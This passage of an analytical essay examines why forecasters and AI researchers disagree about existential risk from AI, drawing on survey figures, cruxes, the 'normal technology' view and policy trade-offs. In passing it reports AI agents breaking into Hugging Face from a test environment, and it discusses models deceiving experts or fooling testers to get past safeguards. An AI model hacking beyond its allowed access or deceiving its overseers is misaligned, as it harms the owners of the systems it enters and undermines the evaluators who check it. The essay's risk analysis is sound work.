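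Two participants, under the aliases Flint and Riley, show why answering even this question would do so little to narrow the disagreement. Flint, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1 per cent and would raise it to 1.3 if testers found such a model. Riley put it at 30 per cent and would raise it to 35 if they found one and lower it to 24 if they didn't. The gap between them, now 29 points, would grow to 34 after a positive finding and shrink to 23 after a negative one. For the median pair in the study, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

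A consistent sceptic can see only a small chance of later becoming much more worried. Someone who puts the existential risk from AI at 0.1 per cent today can't also think there is a one-in-five chance that they will later put it at 1 per cent. The average of their possible future estimates would then be at least 0.2 per cent, so their estimate today should be at least that high.

The sceptics said that theory didn't persuade them but real demonstrations would. Their forecasts only partly support this. Another question was whether a leading model would demonstrate power-seeking by showing it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. If it did, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would have risen from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent, while the median worried participant's would have fallen from 21 to 18 per cent. Some worried participants expected clear warnings to make governments act,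 which could explain the fall.

Participants may have misjudged what would change their minds. Those who were worried seldom expected new policies to affect their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates within weeks because of policymakers' attention. The Hugging Face breach offers a better check, because the study's list of power-seeking behaviour included hacking without instructions. The institute could ask the same 22 people whether the breach changed their estimates as much as they had predicted.

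### The same danger on a different timetable

Both groups gave about a nine-in-ten chance that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100. They defined this as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas of mental work. But they expected very different consequences.

| Median forecast, spring 2023 | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
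| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| A severe outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A severe outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A severe outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| A severe outcome at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

A "severe outcome" meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The two groups' totals over a thousand years are close, but the category is so broad that they may still have disagreed about extinction. These figures are very weak as forecasts of the year 3000. They are more useful as evidence that the sceptics did not believe AI is safe. Most of them seem to have thought the danger would come slowly.

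Sceptics argued that some important tasks might need humans long after AI has mastered the other 95 per cent, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and thought societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI. The median sceptic gave that last outcome a 20 per cent chance, compared with 4 per cent for the median worried participant.

The groups also disagreed about whether advanced AI will require new ideas. Ume, a worried participant, didn't think more computing power alone would produce superintelligence, but thought that "cleverly combining the ingredients that we already have" would, if computing power kept growing. Gus, a sceptic, expected AI to need new conceptual breakthroughs. This resembles the split in Field's survey, where safety researchers were much more likely than others to believe that existing methods can produce AGI.

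The two groups also disagree about whether a capable AI's goals would endanger people. Sceptics pointed out that an AI could have countless goals and that few of them require killing everyone. One asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. Worried participants replied that most goals require resources that people are using, and that an AI could wipe us out as a side effect of taking those resources. The sceptics' point is much weaker if the AI is indifferent to people rather than hateful, because humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting to.

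### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a few decades, while the worried group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

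Whether a forecaster starts by assuming survival or catastrophe can determine the estimate. If five things must go wrong for AI to destroy humanity, and each has an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. If five things must instead go right for humanity to survive, again with even chances, the probability of survival is about 3 per cent and that of catastrophe about 97 per cent. Teshi, a worried participant, called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

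Both calculations are wrong if they treat the steps as independent. An AI that has fooled its testers is more likely to get past its other safeguards, so the chance that all five things go wrong is higher than 3 per cent. A society that gets one precaution right will probably get others right, so the chance of survival is also higher than 3 per cent. Allowing for this would bring the two estimates closer together, but it wouldn't show which list of steps is right.

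In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader argued that sceptics can point to history, whereas anyone predicting a break with it needs a longer argument. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length, and that the argument for AI danger has failed to persuade people with good forecasting records, which is strong evidence against it. That evidence is weaker because superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by even more than the specialists did.

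The two groups also differ in whose judgement they trust, which makes agreement even harder. For the median sceptic, the most informative short-term crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Whether alignment researchers would change their minds was uninformative for the median sceptic but among the most informative cruxes for the worried group.

Researchers seem to disagree more about cause and effect and about what will happen than about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises. The current version covers episodes up to March 2026. The models compared over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk to find the premises at the root of each conflict. On average, 40 per cent of these were beliefs about what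 causes what, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent were about present facts and 11 per cent were values.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of researchers, and people may argue in public from premises that didn't convince them. But the result matches that of the eight-week debate, which used a completely different method. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as "design versus emergence", meaning whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee. Field's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as an agent is nearly the same.

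### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained technologies. They write that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI tend to "treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

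*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on how inventions spread. Narayanan's slides of the same title separate new methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them, such as code editors. People must then adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage takes time, so a sudden jump in what models can do doesn't bring a sudden jump in their effects. According to a course summary by Aalborg University, the paper concludes that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

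The outline in another copy of *AI as Normal Technology* also calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Anyone who agrees will share Dietterich's objection to survey questions that assume superhuman AI will exist.

AI's effects on jobs and economic growth have so far been slow, which supports this view, even though its abilities grew faster than most people forecast. The best reply comes from *AI is not normal technology*, which accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Early electricity and an early superintelligence might both spread slowly, so we can't tell which one we have from how quickly ordinary firms adopt it.

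Events in 2026 strengthen the reply. AI companies can use AI in their own research before the rest of the economy adopts it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, not from a product that customers had adopted. Slow diffusion protects society from harms that need widespread use, but much less from a system that escapes its developer. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have prevented the breach, and they do recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. That is sensible for harms people can recover from, but they cannot recover from extinction.

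Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, observes that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. This describes the sceptics and worriers of 2023 well.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some researchers object less to the estimated probability of extinction from AI than to the attention it gets. In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They accepted that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but called it extremely unlikely. They argued that AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and that a fully automated economy would take so long to build that people would have many chances to intervene.

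Some researchers who consider extinction from AI improbable have argued that making it a global priority takes resources from work on surveillance, disinformation and the effects on workers, because governments can pass only so many laws and academics can study only so many problems. Measures against extinction can also make other problems worse. Restricting the release of open models might help to contain a rogue AI, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. These researchers compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but gets little money because it is so improbable.

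The asteroid comparison assumes that the risk from AI is tiny, which is the point in dispute. Astronomers put the chance of an extinction-level impact this century far below the 5 per cent that the median AI researcher gave for AI. If the AI risk is also tiny, Richards and colleagues are right about priorities, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent has no reason to accept the comparison.

Attention to one problem also doesn't always take attention from the other. Richards and colleagues concede that some rules would help with both, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and that research on manipulative AI is useful now. Outside audits and better security would probably also help with both. The objection still has force where measures conflict, as with open models.

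They also inferred from researchers' behaviour that most don't believe in the danger, since believers would want to stop AI research or regulate it like nuclear technology. That inference was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now. More than half of the researchers in one 2026 survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, and Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic even though he puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent.

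Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a more cautious version of the case. It describes AI systems as tools without purposes of their own but still treats alignment as a serious unsolved problem, because a tool can carry out a badly specified task too well. This corrects Field's two clusters by showing that someone can hold the tool view without thinking AI is safe. The article put urgent harms first because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By late 2026 there was plenty of such evidence. The article also said protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence approached, so by its own reasoning the priorities should have changed.

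### Academic caution

Professional habits may explain why some researchers avoid the subject. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a 2017 meeting of academics, people from the technology industry and "futurists" at Asilomar, California. A stranger at Conitzer's table opened the conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics like Conitzer disliked such talk. Their field had been through "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much, and they had learned to value rigorous results over predictions.

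This is one professor's recollection, and futurists are not quite the same group as today's safety researchers. The surveys also suggest that caution affects what academics talk about more than what they believe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, university and industry researchers gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, though there were only about 14 of them.

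If a dislike of speculation kept some researchers from expecting danger, it should matter less as AI's capabilities become visible, and Conitzer thinks this is happening. The two groups are now harder to tell apart, and AI researchers struggle to name a concrete task that AI certainly won't be able to do soon.

People who take the danger seriously can still disagree about what it is. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Everyone in the group was sceptical that it should go ahead, but their conditions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

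Conitzer thinks the researchers were imagining different outcomes, so two people with the same p(doom) could be worried about different kinds of AI. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. The most extreme possibility was AI that people can't understand at all, for which asking humans their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

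### What the disagreement means for policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they write that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. They admit that immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who still argue about the nature of matter can't build an atomic bomb. But they argue that AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them.

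The last point is strong, but the historical comparison is weaker. Nuclear weapons destroy cities when they work as intended, so it was easy to agree about them. Researchers disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity without anyone intending it to, and even a mature field might be divided on a question like that.

Others conclude that the estimates deserve little weight in policy. Richards and colleagues argue that, with opinions so diverse, multiplying a tiny probability by an unlimited loss can't justify making extinction risk a priority. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

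That is a good reason not to base policy on one person's estimate of 20 per cent, but it doesn't justify acting as if the figure were zero. Zero is also an estimate, and it has less support among researchers than 5 per cent does. Ignoring the numbers brings back the argument about who has the burden of proof.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the policy. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk by a tenth, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. If the risk is 20 per cent, the worried group's final estimate, the precaution would save 160 million lives on average. If it is 0.12 per cent, the sceptics' estimate, the precaution would still save nearly a million, which is enough to justify a lot of testing and security work. Several sceptics shared this view, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The disagreement matters much more when deciding whether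 to halt all AI research, because that would mean giving up large benefits, including medical ones that might save lives.
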